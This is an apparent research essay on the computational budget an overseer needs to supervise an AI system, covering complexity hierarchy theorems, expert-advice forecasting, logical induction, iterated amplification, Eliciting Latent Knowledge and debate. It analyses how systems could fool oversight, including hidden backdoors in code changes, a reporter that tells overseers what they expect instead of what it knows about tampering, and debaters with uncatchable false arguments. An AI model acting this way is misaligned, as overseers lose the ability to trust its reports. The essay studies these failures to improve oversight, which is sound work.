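*Computational complexity via programming languages* (Ben-Amram and Jones, 2000) proves similar theorems for programs that can guess. Ben-Amram later showed that when a time bound grows polynomially but faster than n, raising it by any fixed percentage, even 1%, lets some program solve a problem that no program could solve within the original bound.

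Kenneth Regan suggested a reason for the difference. In ten steps, a tape head can reach only 21 squares, so one symbol from a larger alphabet can encode them all. In a tree, ten steps down from the root can lead to any of 1,024 places, too many to pack together in the same way. Regan did not prove a general theorem, but Martin Hühne proved that the usual kind of speed-up fails on machines with tree-shaped storage.

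A claim that k = 10 is enough for oversight therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a step. HCH seems closer to Jones's language than to a Turing machine, since a person can't learn to take in a thousand pages at a glance. But the system under oversight may run on chips that multiply matrices in one operation, and a new chip could change k even if nobody has learned anything new.

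### Machines that guess and machines that alternate

In max-HCH, an optimiser supplies the best answer and a person only has to check it. The nearest model in complexity theory is a nondeterministic machine, which may guess at any step and answers "yes" if at least one series of guesses leads to "yes". NP is the class of problems that such machines can solve in polynomial time.

The diagonal argument doesn't directly apply to nondeterministic machines, because one such machine can't simply reverse another's answer. To turn a "no" into a "yes", it would have to check that every series of guesses the other machine could make leads to "no", and a single series of guesses can't establish that.

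Stephen Cook proved the first time hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic machines in 1972, and Stanislav Žák found a simple proof in 1983. Given a machine M with a smaller time budget, Žák builds a machine that must differ from M on some input. His machine mostly copies M's answers. On an input of length 100, it gives M's answer for length 101; on length 101, it gives M's answer for length 102, and so on. At the end of a very long chain, it gives the opposite of M's answer for length 100. The input is by then so long that the machine has time to try every possible guess on the short one. If M agreed with this machine everywhere, all of M's answers along the chain would have to be equal, but the last would also have to be the opposite of the first, which is a contradiction.

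The resulting theorem is tighter than the one for ordinary machines. The larger budget at length n only has to grow faster than the smaller budget at length n + 1. The theorem needs no logarithmic factor because a guessing machine can guess the whole record of M's run and then check it one tape at a time.

Full max-HCH lets the people who check answers consult the optimiser too, which makes it more like an alternating machine, one that can switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply" steps. With no limit on the number of switches, the machine can easily reverse an answer by exchanging the two kinds of step, so the diagonal argument works directly.

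Nobody has proved that a larger budget of switches, rather than steps, lets a polynomial-time machine solve more problems. The polynomial hierarchy arranges problems by the number of switches such a machine needs. NP is the first level, claims of the form "there is a plan such that every objection fails" are on the second, and each further switch adds a level. Most theorists believe that every level contains problems missing from the one below. A proof would also settle the field's best-known open question, whether P equals NP, because if they are equal, all the levels are equal to P.

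Christiano hoped that a debate with n rounds between perfect debaters would dominate fast computations with n − 1 rounds of alternation. No one has proved even that the extra round makes any new problem solvable. If the polynomial hierarchy collapsed, though, oversight wouldn't necessarily suffer, because short debates could then decide everything that longer debates of this kind can.

Each of these theorems compares machines of the same kind, so they don't establish how much time an overseer without an optimiser needs to match a system that searches well. In particular, they leave open whether P equals NP, because they don't relate deterministic time to nondeterministic time.

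### What advice adds

Christiano's second target gives the overseer advice as well as a larger budget. In the standard definition of advice, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced around 1980, a machine receives an extra string that depends only on the length of its input, so all 100-bit inputs come with the same string. The string is correct by definition, and nobody has to be able to compute it.

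One bit of such advice for each input length can let a machine solve a problem that no algorithm can. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every n, whether program n in a numbered list of all computer programs ever stops. If the input is a row of n ones, there is only one input of each length, so the advice bit can be the answer, and the machine outputs it.

Advice also fills a gap in the hierarchy theorems. Nobody has proved a theorem as tight as the ones above for machines that toss coins and may err with a small probability, a class that resembles AI systems that sample their answers at random. This is because nobody knows how to list exactly those machines whose error stays small on every input. In 2004, Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam proved such a theorem for machines that also get one bit of advice.

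Advice probably can't replace search in general. Karp and Lipton proved that if polynomial-length advice let ordinary machines solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A step in their proof also applies to advice from an untrusted source. Suppose the advice is a program claimed to determine whether any Sudoku grid has a solution. The machine can fill in a grid one cell at a time, using the program after each entry to check whether the grid can still be completed, and then verify the finished grid. This procedure exposes a false "yes" but not a false "no".

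Christiano's advice is more like a nondeterministic guess than like Karp and Lipton's string, because the optimiser chooses it afresh for each question and HCH has to judge whether to believe it. If the advice points to four faulty lines, HCH can check them, as it could check a finished Sudoku grid. Advice that the code has no backdoors is harder to check, which makes it closer to the false "no".

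### Why a hierarchy theorem is not dominance

Suppose M reads program code and answers "yes" if the code contains a backdoor and "no" otherwise. When D receives M's own code, it runs M on that code and reverses the answer, so if M answers "no", D answers "yes". That is the correct answer to D's problem, which is to contradict M, but it doesn't show whether M contains a backdoor.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the larger budget helps with any problem less contrived than D's. Even for D's problem, it rules out only faster programs that are right about every input, so a faster program may still be right about most of them.

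Using the extra budget to rerun the system, C, doesn't achieve dominance either. If C is the log-determinant program from the previous section and prints 1/3, the rerun also prints 1/3, with no indication that the number is the probability of a large rise in the stock market. Dominance also covers beliefs about quantities that C never prints, and no hierarchy theorem has such a condition.

### Prediction with expert advice

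The known results closest to dominance concern prediction. In the simplest setting, each of N programs gives a probability for some event in every round. A forecaster combines these probabilities into one, and then everyone learns whether the event occurred. The loss for the round is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if the event occurs and 0.8 if it doesn't.

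The forecaster starts by giving every program a weight of 1 and always forecasts the weighted average of their predictions. After each round, it multiplies each program's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, so programs that predict badly soon have little effect on the forecast.

To see why this works, let L be the forecaster's total loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best program. The best program's weight alone is e^(−ηL*), so the sum of the weights is at least that. But the sum starts at N, and a standard inequality shows that in each round it shrinks at least by the factor e^(−η × forecaster's loss + η²/8). Comparing the two gives

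L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the right side becomes √(T ln N / 2). With 1,000 programs and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and each term is about 93. The forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best program by at most about 186, or less than 0.02 a round. This holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary.

The forecaster has to run all 1,000 programs, so it needs about 1,000 times the budget of one, plus a little for the weights. This is a proved increase by an explicit factor, N, the number of programs. If the forecaster instead considers every program up to 100 bits long, N is about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The bound on the excess loss rises only to about 592, because it depends on the logarithm of N, but the budget rises in proportion to N.

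The guarantee is also weaker than dominance because it covers only total loss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 code changes contain backdoors, and one program identifies all of them. A forecaster that always gives a probability of zero misses every backdoor, yet its total loss of 100 is within the bound of 186. Better guarantees exist for cases like this one, where one of the 1,000 programs never errs. A forecaster that follows the majority of the remaining programs and discards every program that errs makes at most nine mistakes, since each mistake removes at least half of the remaining programs. When even the best program errs often, no such small limit applies, and the forecaster's errors could fall on the changes that matter most.

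### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output. Its reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. A slow deductive process proves more sentences each day, and traders buy and sell at the current prices.

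A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit the market.

This is close to the dominance condition, with a trading rule in place of Φ. Version 2 of the table of code changes in the previous section had ten changes that the overseer rated at 0.1 and the system at 0.7, and four of them had backdoors. A trader who buys one share in each "backdoor" claim at 10 cents spends $1 and receives $4. If such batches kept coming and their outcomes became known, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor would therefore have to change its prices, provided that the system's estimates take only polynomial time to compute.

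Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist, by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into a single trading firm that gives later traders less weight. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader on the list can.

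The inductor often learns patterns long before deduction confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and the program takes ever longer to run. For large enough n, the inductor will give a probability near 1 to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the program needs. The probabilities it gives to the three possible outputs will also add up to nearly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Ramanujan's claims to trust later ones whose proofs were out of reach.

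The drawback is the algorithm's running time, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal". To test one candidate list of prices, the algorithm considers every way that the sentences involved could be true or false, and 100 sentences allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an exact running time because it depends on details such as the order of the traders. They also prove that no computable function can give an upper bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of each provable sentence, since such a function could be used to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

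Logical induction therefore gives no value for k. It shows that a reasoner with far more time can eventually avoid exploitation by a whole class of faster strategies. The same construction also works against traders limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, though with weaker guarantees.

### Questions that never get an answer

Both methods learn from outcomes. The forecaster changes its weights only after an event. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error goes to zero on a sequence of claims when a polynomial-time machine can work out each answer before the next prediction is due. Without such feedback, even good probabilities can look bad for a long time. Their example is a sequence of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. The right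 probability for every claim is 0.5, but it can look wrong for a billion claims in a row within a single block.

Rare feedback can still be enough, as long as every question has some chance of receiving it. Suppose the forecaster learns the outcome of about 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds, chosen at random so that no program can predict which. A standard bound then limits the expected excess loss to about 1,175, or 0.12 a round. This is over six times the earlier figure, but the bound per round still falls towards zero as the numbers of rounds and checks grow.

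Random checks don't help with questions that nobody can check. Suppose two programs give the same probability for every claim that people eventually settle, but one puts the probability that a particular network contains a hidden plan at 0.02 and the other puts it at 0.9. Their weights stay equal forever, so the forecaster counts both estimates equally. Running more programs only adds more estimates that no outcome will ever distinguish.

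Even when claims remain unsettled, traders in a logical inductor can profit from contradictions between prices, because they don't need to know which claims are true. If "this code has a backdoor" costs 60 cents and "this code has a security flaw" costs 40, a trader can sell the first and buy the second, gaining at least 20 cents whatever the truth is, since every backdoor is a security flaw. So the inductor's probabilities for unsettled claims will eventually be consistent with each other. But prices of 1 cent for both claims are as consistent as prices of 99 cents for both, and traders can get evidence about which is closer to the truth only through logical links to claims that do get settled.

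## Iterated amplification: an overseer built from copies of the system

Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions that outcomes will never settle, or will settle too late to learn from. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where evidence about long-term results takes around ten years to arrive. The training signal comes from a person working with several copies of the system being trained. The person makes k calls to these copies, which gives the overseer its larger computing budget.

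### One round, and then six

In each round, a person H answers questions, making k calls to the current system X for help with each one. Training then adjusts X to give the same answers in a single call, and H uses the improved X in the next round.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to imitate those answers, which lets H break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle. Even if ten copies of X working together do only a little better than one, X still has something to learn from them.

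Suppose k is 10. After one round, a call to X stands for ten calls to the original system plus H's work in combining the replies. After two rounds it stands for 100 calls, and after six for a tree with a million calls at the bottom and about 111,000 copies of H above them. Nobody runs the full tree, which would take 100 billion calls for 100,000 questions. Six rounds with 100,000 training questions each take 6 million calls to produce the answers.

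In any one round, the overseer has only about ten times the system's computing budget, the ratio in Christiano's target with k = 10. The factor of a million comes from compounding over six rounds, so the scheme requires the overseer to stay ahead of the system in every round.

### What training has to compress

If X stays the same size, a call takes as much computation after the sixth round as before the first. Training therefore has to make one call produce what would otherwise take a million. The time hierarchy theorem implies that this can't work for every problem, so amplification depends on useful problems being solvable with less computation.

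A trained system can often reach the same answer as a tree of people with much less computation. A tree could add the whole numbers from 1 to a million by splitting the list into ever shorter pieces, but a system that has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs one multiplication and one division. Different branches of a tree may also ask the same question thousands of times, such as what a particular function in a program returns, and a trained system can store the answer in its weights. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained system, X, to learn methods of its own, since splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. X's reasoning may therefore look nothing like the tree's, and training doesn't preserve the subquestions that a person could have read in the tree.

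Errors also compound. Suppose H needs all ten replies to be right, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. H's answer is wrong about 1% of the time. If X copies H perfectly, the error rate rises to about 10% in the next round and 63% in the round after that. If a tree has a million calls at the bottom, the error rate there must be about one in ten million for a 90% chance that every reply is right. H can ask for the same fact in several ways and compare the replies, but copies of one network are likely to make the same mistakes.

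### A fixed number of calls or a budget that can grow

"Amplification" can refer to two procedures. Amplify(X) lets H call X a bounded number of times, say ten, so a very long computation requires repeating the whole procedure. Amplify(X, n) takes the number of calls as a parameter, so it can make a million calls on one question directly. In both cases, the overseer gains only more computation and data.

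The procedures fail in different ways, though. Amplify(X, 1,000,000) needs no training between levels, so X can't pick up errors by copying, but every answer takes a million calls. Repeating Amplify(X) with training in between takes only one call per answer, but every round of training has to work. Christiano's target is closer to Amplify(X, n), so even a proof of it would leave open whether training preserves the larger process's knowledge.

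### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, training X on easy versions before the full-sized ones in the table.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up if the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times? | Halve the number of repetitions | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
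| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |

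H was a hand-written program rather than a person. A second network learned to predict H's decisions and made most of them in its place, so training needed only thousands of calls to H. Training the same kind of network directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks and was, at worst, modestly slower than direct training.

These experiments also show how much computation the larger budget adds to training. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X, and as many to the network that predicted H. But training used each answer about ten times, so the total computation per question only about doubled. An overseer with several times the system's budget may therefore increase the computation needed for training by a much smaller factor, provided that training can reuse its answers.

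The shortest-path task doesn't break down into a tree of smaller questions. To find the first point on a path, H asks X that same question, gets a second candidate from X or from a random guess, and keeps whichever seems better. A program that followed this procedure recursively would never finish, because answering the question would require first answering the same question. Training can still use the procedure, because X's first answers are random and each comparison improves them slightly.

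The compression was far smaller than a factor of a million. The largest wildcard question requires adding 64 values, and the longest permutation question requires 63 look-ups. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said they expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

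OpenAI researchers tried part of this approach in 2021, when they trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries matched human quality for about 5% of the books. People judged the summaries, but a fixed procedure split the text. The trained system still went through every summarising step for each book, so the project didn't test whether one call to the model could replace many.

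A more recent related method, *EnsemW2S* (2025), also uses a group of weaker models as the overseer. It trains several weak models on data that people can label, combines their output token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and uses the combined output to train a stronger model. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. However, the weak models pool their answers to a question instead of dividing it into subquestions, so the improvement is evidence that a larger group helps but not evidence for amplification itself.

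### What the overseer has to know

In the 2018 experiments, X learned by copying the overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead have H and the copies of X score X's outputs, and train X to get high scores. This changes what the overseer needs, because X may find high-scoring answers that the overseer would never have thought of and doesn't understand, whereas by copying it can learn only answers that the overseer produced.

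Suppose the new system proposes a code change and has learned during training that one of the library calls lets attackers in. If H and the ten copies don't know this, they may give the change a high score, and training will then make such changes more common. Preventing this requires informed oversight, which means the overseer knows whatever the system knew when it acted. H with ten copies of the old X must therefore dominate the new X in every round.

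The requirement can be hard to meet even though the new X should be only modestly more capable than the old one. The new X may have learned something in training that the old X never did, and asking ten copies of the old X instead of one won't reveal it. A failure also carries over, because the system that fooled the overseer in one round helps the overseer in the next.

The overseer has to discover the facts that a system relies on, but it doesn't have to understand everything about how the system works. For some systems, there may be very few facts to discover. A program that fits a straight line to a million data points does a calculation that its user could never do by hand, yet it probably relies only on facts that the user already knows.

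### Which problems amplification could solve

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, asks which problems such schemes could solve if training worked perfectly. He replaces the human overseer with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time and can query the model, M, during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any model with the best possible training score solves the problem.

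Hubinger considers several methods related to amplification. In the imitative version, M copies the answers that H gives with M's help. In approval-based amplification, H scores how close M's answer is to the one H would have given. In recursive reward modelling, an assisted H evaluates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict these evaluations, and the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward. He also distinguishes weak HCH, where messages are ordinary text, from strong HCH, where a message can contain pointers to text of any length that H doesn't have to read in full.

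His first results put three of these schemes in PSPACE. Soon afterwards, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised them to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. R, in the last row, contains every yes-or-no problem that some algorithm can always settle, however long it takes.

| Proposal | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating H without help | P | P |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
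| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | R |

These are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to reach further.

The proof for weak HCH shows how H can get an answer from a computation that is far too long to follow. Take a Turing machine that runs for t steps, where t may be exponential in the length of the input. The tape may also be exponentially long, so H can't even read it. H asks about one step and one square at a time:

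1. To answer the original question, H asks M for the machine's state after step t and reports whether that state means "yes".
2. To find the state after step i, H asks M for the state after step i − 1, the symbol under the head, and the symbols on either side of it. H then applies the machine's rules once.
3. To find the symbol a certain distance from the head after step i, H works out which way the head moved in that step and asks M about the corresponding square one step earlier.
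4. For step 0, H already knows the answers, which are the starting state and an empty tape.

Each answer takes H a few calls to M and little work. The step numbers are also short enough to handle, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only about a thousand binary digits. If M always gives the answer that H would give with M's help, M's answers are right for step 0, therefore for step 1, and so on up to step t.

The first version of the proof, which reached only PSPACE, had H include the machine's whole tape in each question. That works only while the tape is short enough for H to copy. With pointers, H can pass a tape of any length without copying it, which is how strong HCH reaches R.

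M does all the heavy computation in these proofs. For a machine that runs for only 1,000 steps, H's strategy involves about a million different questions, and a tree that recomputed the answer every time a question recurred would need more than 10³⁰⁰ calls. M has to answer each question in one call. The theorem therefore gives the overseer a polynomial budget but requires a much larger one for the system, the reverse of Christiano's target. It also assumes that M has the best possible training score, without showing that H could tell whether M has reached it.

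A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build the perfectly trained systems that the proofs describe, so arguments about their safety may not apply to real systems. Another reader noted that this assumes PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved. The objection doesn't need that assumption when applied to the later result, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that EXP contains problems outside P. Hubinger accepted that arguments about perfectly trained systems don't necessarily apply to real models, and said that one would need guarantees that hold before training reaches its optimum.

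Commenters also disputed representing a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. One pointed out that they could solve any logic puzzle of a certain type with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is among the hardest in NP. The same commenter couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Hubinger regards the proofs as something like analogies for comparing the proposals' theoretical power. The proofs show how small local checks can add up to a very long computation, but they don't give a value of k for any real overseer.

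### A system that imitates its overseer

Informed oversight would be much easier if the overseer could ask the system what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training a system to answer such questions might fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose forecast looks best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks right. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the picture.

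A second part of the system, the reporter, learns to answer questions by using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on easy cases where they are sure of the answer. The report considers two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

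The translator and the simulator both give perfect answers in training. If a theft occurs that nobody could detect from the video, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's answer is that it is safe. Training might even favour the simulator, because when people label a case wrongly, the simulator reproduces their mistake and the translator is penalised for its correct answer.

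With enough AI help, people might understand the vault well enough to label the hard cases too, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu find a counterexample even when they grant, for the sake of argument, that amplification or debate produces honest and capable assistants. The predictor learned about the world by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. People and their assistants learn by something more like science, through arguments and experiments they can follow, and may need much more computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, training a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation than training a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts proteins' shapes.

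This affects how large k needs to be. The report's goal is a solution that uses only slightly more computation than training the original system. If learning some fact about transistors through science takes a thousand times as much computation as learning it through gradient descent, an overseer with ten times the training budget won't learn it, and the vault's AI could use that fact to fool the camera. The report presents this case as plausible but doesn't estimate the real ratio.

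### Making imitation expensive

One of the report's proposals is to penalise the reporter during training for the computation it uses. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole line of reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up something that the predictor has already computed. If the labels come from a person with a thousand AI assistants, the simulator has to imitate the assistants as well, so giving the overseer more help should increase the computation needed to imitate it.

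The proposal works only if imitating the assisted person takes more computation than direct translation. If, to use invented numbers, direct translation takes 10¹⁰ steps per answer, imitating an unaided person takes 10⁹, and imitating the person with a thousand assistants takes 10¹², then a penalty on computation would favour the simulator of the unaided person over the translator, but the translator over the simulator of the assisted person. The overseer would then be useful even if it lacked some of the system's information.

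Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two ways for this to fail. One is that translation may take more computation as the predictor grows. They model the predictor's knowledge as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and suppose that it has 10¹³ variables. Answering almost any question could then require looking at a great many of them, while the computation needed to imitate a person might stay the same.

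Imitation may also take little computation on the questions that come up in training. Some problems, such as recovering a message from a strong cipher, are far too hard for any simulator, but they may also be too hard for the translator and so give it no advantage. The training data would have to include problems that require much computation from the simulator and little from the translator. With the numbers above, a shortcut that guesses the assisted overseer's verdicts in 10⁹ steps would again make the simulator the reporter that needs less computation. The report presents this proposal as more hopeful than its earlier ones and leaves open whether suitable training data exist.

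A refinement penalises the reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera shows, so an honest reporter could answer early. But if a thief first disables the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief will take it. A dishonest reporter can then answer sooner than an honest one.

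Another proposal has people compare the reporter's answers across many situations. A reporter that describes tampering only when a person could have spotted it may be exposed when it gives different answers about two nearly identical thefts. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter would need a consistent false story about every situation, which might take more computation than telling the truth. According to the report, however, passing these comparisons depends mostly on what people can check, so with a large enough predictor, it could still take less computation than honest translation.

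Researchers later combined these penalties in a "consistent circuit prior". A circuit prior favours the reporter that can be built from the fewest elementary operations, so it penalises both long programs and long running times. With consistency checks added, an imitator needs extra operations to generate details that fit together, while a translator can take them from the predictor. The researchers concluded that consistency helps, but that the reporter may still describe the consistent world that is simplest or fastest to compute instead of the true one.

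The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a way to invent such details with little computation. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the video. If a person would give the diamond a 95% chance of being safe, the reporter would output "safe" in about 95% of similar cases. Its answers would depend on the predictor's internal state, as an honest reporter's would, but would contain none of the predictor's information about the diamond. This method is much simpler and faster than translating whenever simulating a person is.

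In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center turned to the less demanding task of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts only a convincing picture. An overseer could do this by noticing that the model had reached its usual prediction through an unusual internal process, even if the overseer could not describe the theft.

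Other researchers have built working tools that describe a network's internal state in words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and used it to uncover hidden instructions governing that model's behaviour. They trained it on activations paired with questions and answers, so the tool, like the reporter in the vault, has to generalise from cases where someone could supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, generate explanations without such labelled answers. That removes one reason for a reporter to copy human judgements, but an overseer who relies on the explanations still needs a way to check whether they omit a fact the model is using.

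## Debate with unlimited debaters, and why limited ones fail

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who runs in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Their theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computation, but real debaters have limits. When researchers later staged debates between people, those defending wrong answers could often build arguments whose flaws their opponents couldn't find.

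### Debate as a game on a formula

To prove the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. With no debate, the judge can decide the problems in P. With one statement from a debater, it can decide those in NP, and each further statement, made by the two debaters in turn, adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

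The proof relies on formulas that two players fill in by turns, a game that also appears in the University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity* (2022), a set of lecture slides. Take three variables, a, b and c, each of which can be true or false, and the formula

∃a ∀b ∃c: (a or b) and (b = c).

In words, there is a value of a such that, for every value of b, there is a value of c that makes both conditions hold. Alice argues that the formula is true, so she chooses the "there is" values, a and c. Bob argues that it is false and chooses b. The judge then substitutes the three values and checks the two conditions.

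Alice should set a to true. Whatever Bob picks for b, she can then copy it for c, and both conditions hold. If she sets a to false, Bob sets b to false too, and the first condition fails. The formula is therefore true, and Alice wins if she plays well. The order of moves matters because if Alice had to set c before Bob set b, Bob could choose the opposite value and win.

Three variables allow eight games, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. The best opening move may depend on all of those games, but the judge still sees only one and does one check. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice who watches two experts play Go. The novice can't tell which moves are good but can count the score at the end.

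The mathematics is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in *Alternation* (1981) that alternating machines, which can make both kinds of move, solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve with polynomial memory. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits an earlier version to Chandra and Stockmeyer (1976) and describes the same game as a debate between two competitors with unlimited computing power, supervised by a limited verifier.

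One direction of this equivalence is easy to prove, since an ordinary computer can play through the possible debates one at a time. The other direction is harder, because a computation with little memory may still run for an exponential number of steps, and the debaters have to settle its outcome in a short debate.

### Halving a long computation

A computation that uses S bits of memory can be in only about 2^S different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Alice claims that the computation ends with "yes" and states what the memory contained at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong. Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

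This is also an alternating game, since Alice claims that there is a midpoint for which both halves are correct. Each midpoint takes S bits to write down, so the debate takes about S² bits. The National Taiwan University lecture notes *Alternating Turing machines* (2022) give the same bound. A computation with 1,000 bits of memory could run for about 10³⁰¹ steps, but the debate about it would take only about a million bits.

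Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She correctly says that four of them are below 8, which commits her to three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that there are only two, so he picks that half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob picks 14–15. Alice has to name one of these as prime. She names 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

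Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would take about 200 rounds, but the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10³⁰ steps to produce the counts. Alice would need the same counts to tell the truth. For PSPACE problems in general, every known method requires an exponential number of steps from the honest debater. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the original proposal's assumption of unlimited debaters too strong.

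In this theorem, the judge has a limited budget and both debaters have unlimited ones, whereas Christiano's target gives the overseer k times the system's budget. "Winning" also means less here than in his target, because the judge gets the right answer to a yes-or-no question but may learn nothing else that the debaters know.

Later theorems reduced the judge's work further, but not the debaters'. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that a verifier who can toss coins needs to inspect only a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it is, if the verifier is allowed to accept false claims with some limited probability. Their debates could be much longer than the original ones. Drucker shortened them to nearly the size of the circuit the original verifier would use. His construction requires the debaters to decode messages that no known method could decode efficiently,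 which is acceptable only because they have unlimited computing power.

Chance events are a problem even for unlimited debaters. If a process involves coin tosses, Alice can claim that a hundred in a row came up heads. Each result is plausible by itself, so Bob has no single step to attack, even though the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues can restore the theorem by specifying the outcomes of the tosses in the question. But they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if small changes early in the process have large effects later.

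### Whether one statement gives the power of NP

Even the claim that one statement gives the judge the power of NP is disputed. Suppose the question is whether a van can visit fifty towns in under 2,000 kilometres. A debater proposes a route, and the judge adds up the distances. The claim holds if the judge always adds them up correctly.

Abram Demski argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that human judges don't work like this. In the comments, he imagines a judge who approves any route that the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without looking at the distances. A debater who wants to win and can make only one statement will choose the most convincing one, true or not. If the debate continues, an opponent can explain the mistake. In Demski's model, later statements therefore correct the judge's errors rather than add computing power.

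A commenter replied that the difficulty arises only because the judge must pick a winner. If the judge could say "I don't know", and the debaters then got no reward or split it, one statement would again give the power of NP. Demski answered that people are too easy to manipulate on messy questions. The commenter agreed that this explained their disagreement, but thought a judge could still do better by always asking for the best objection to an argument before accepting it.

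Permission to abstain helps a judge who realises that the route needs checking, but not one who hears "peaceful" and feels certain. A judge who asks for the best objection relies on a second statement, so the commenter's rule no longer shows what one statement can do.

Demski also questions what the judge must take on trust in longer debates. In the prime-counting debate, the judge accepts Alice's count for a range unless Bob disputes it. This makes sense only if at least one debater is honest and an honest debater can spot a false count. Demski would prefer a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits, even though debate might then only approximate NP.

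### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

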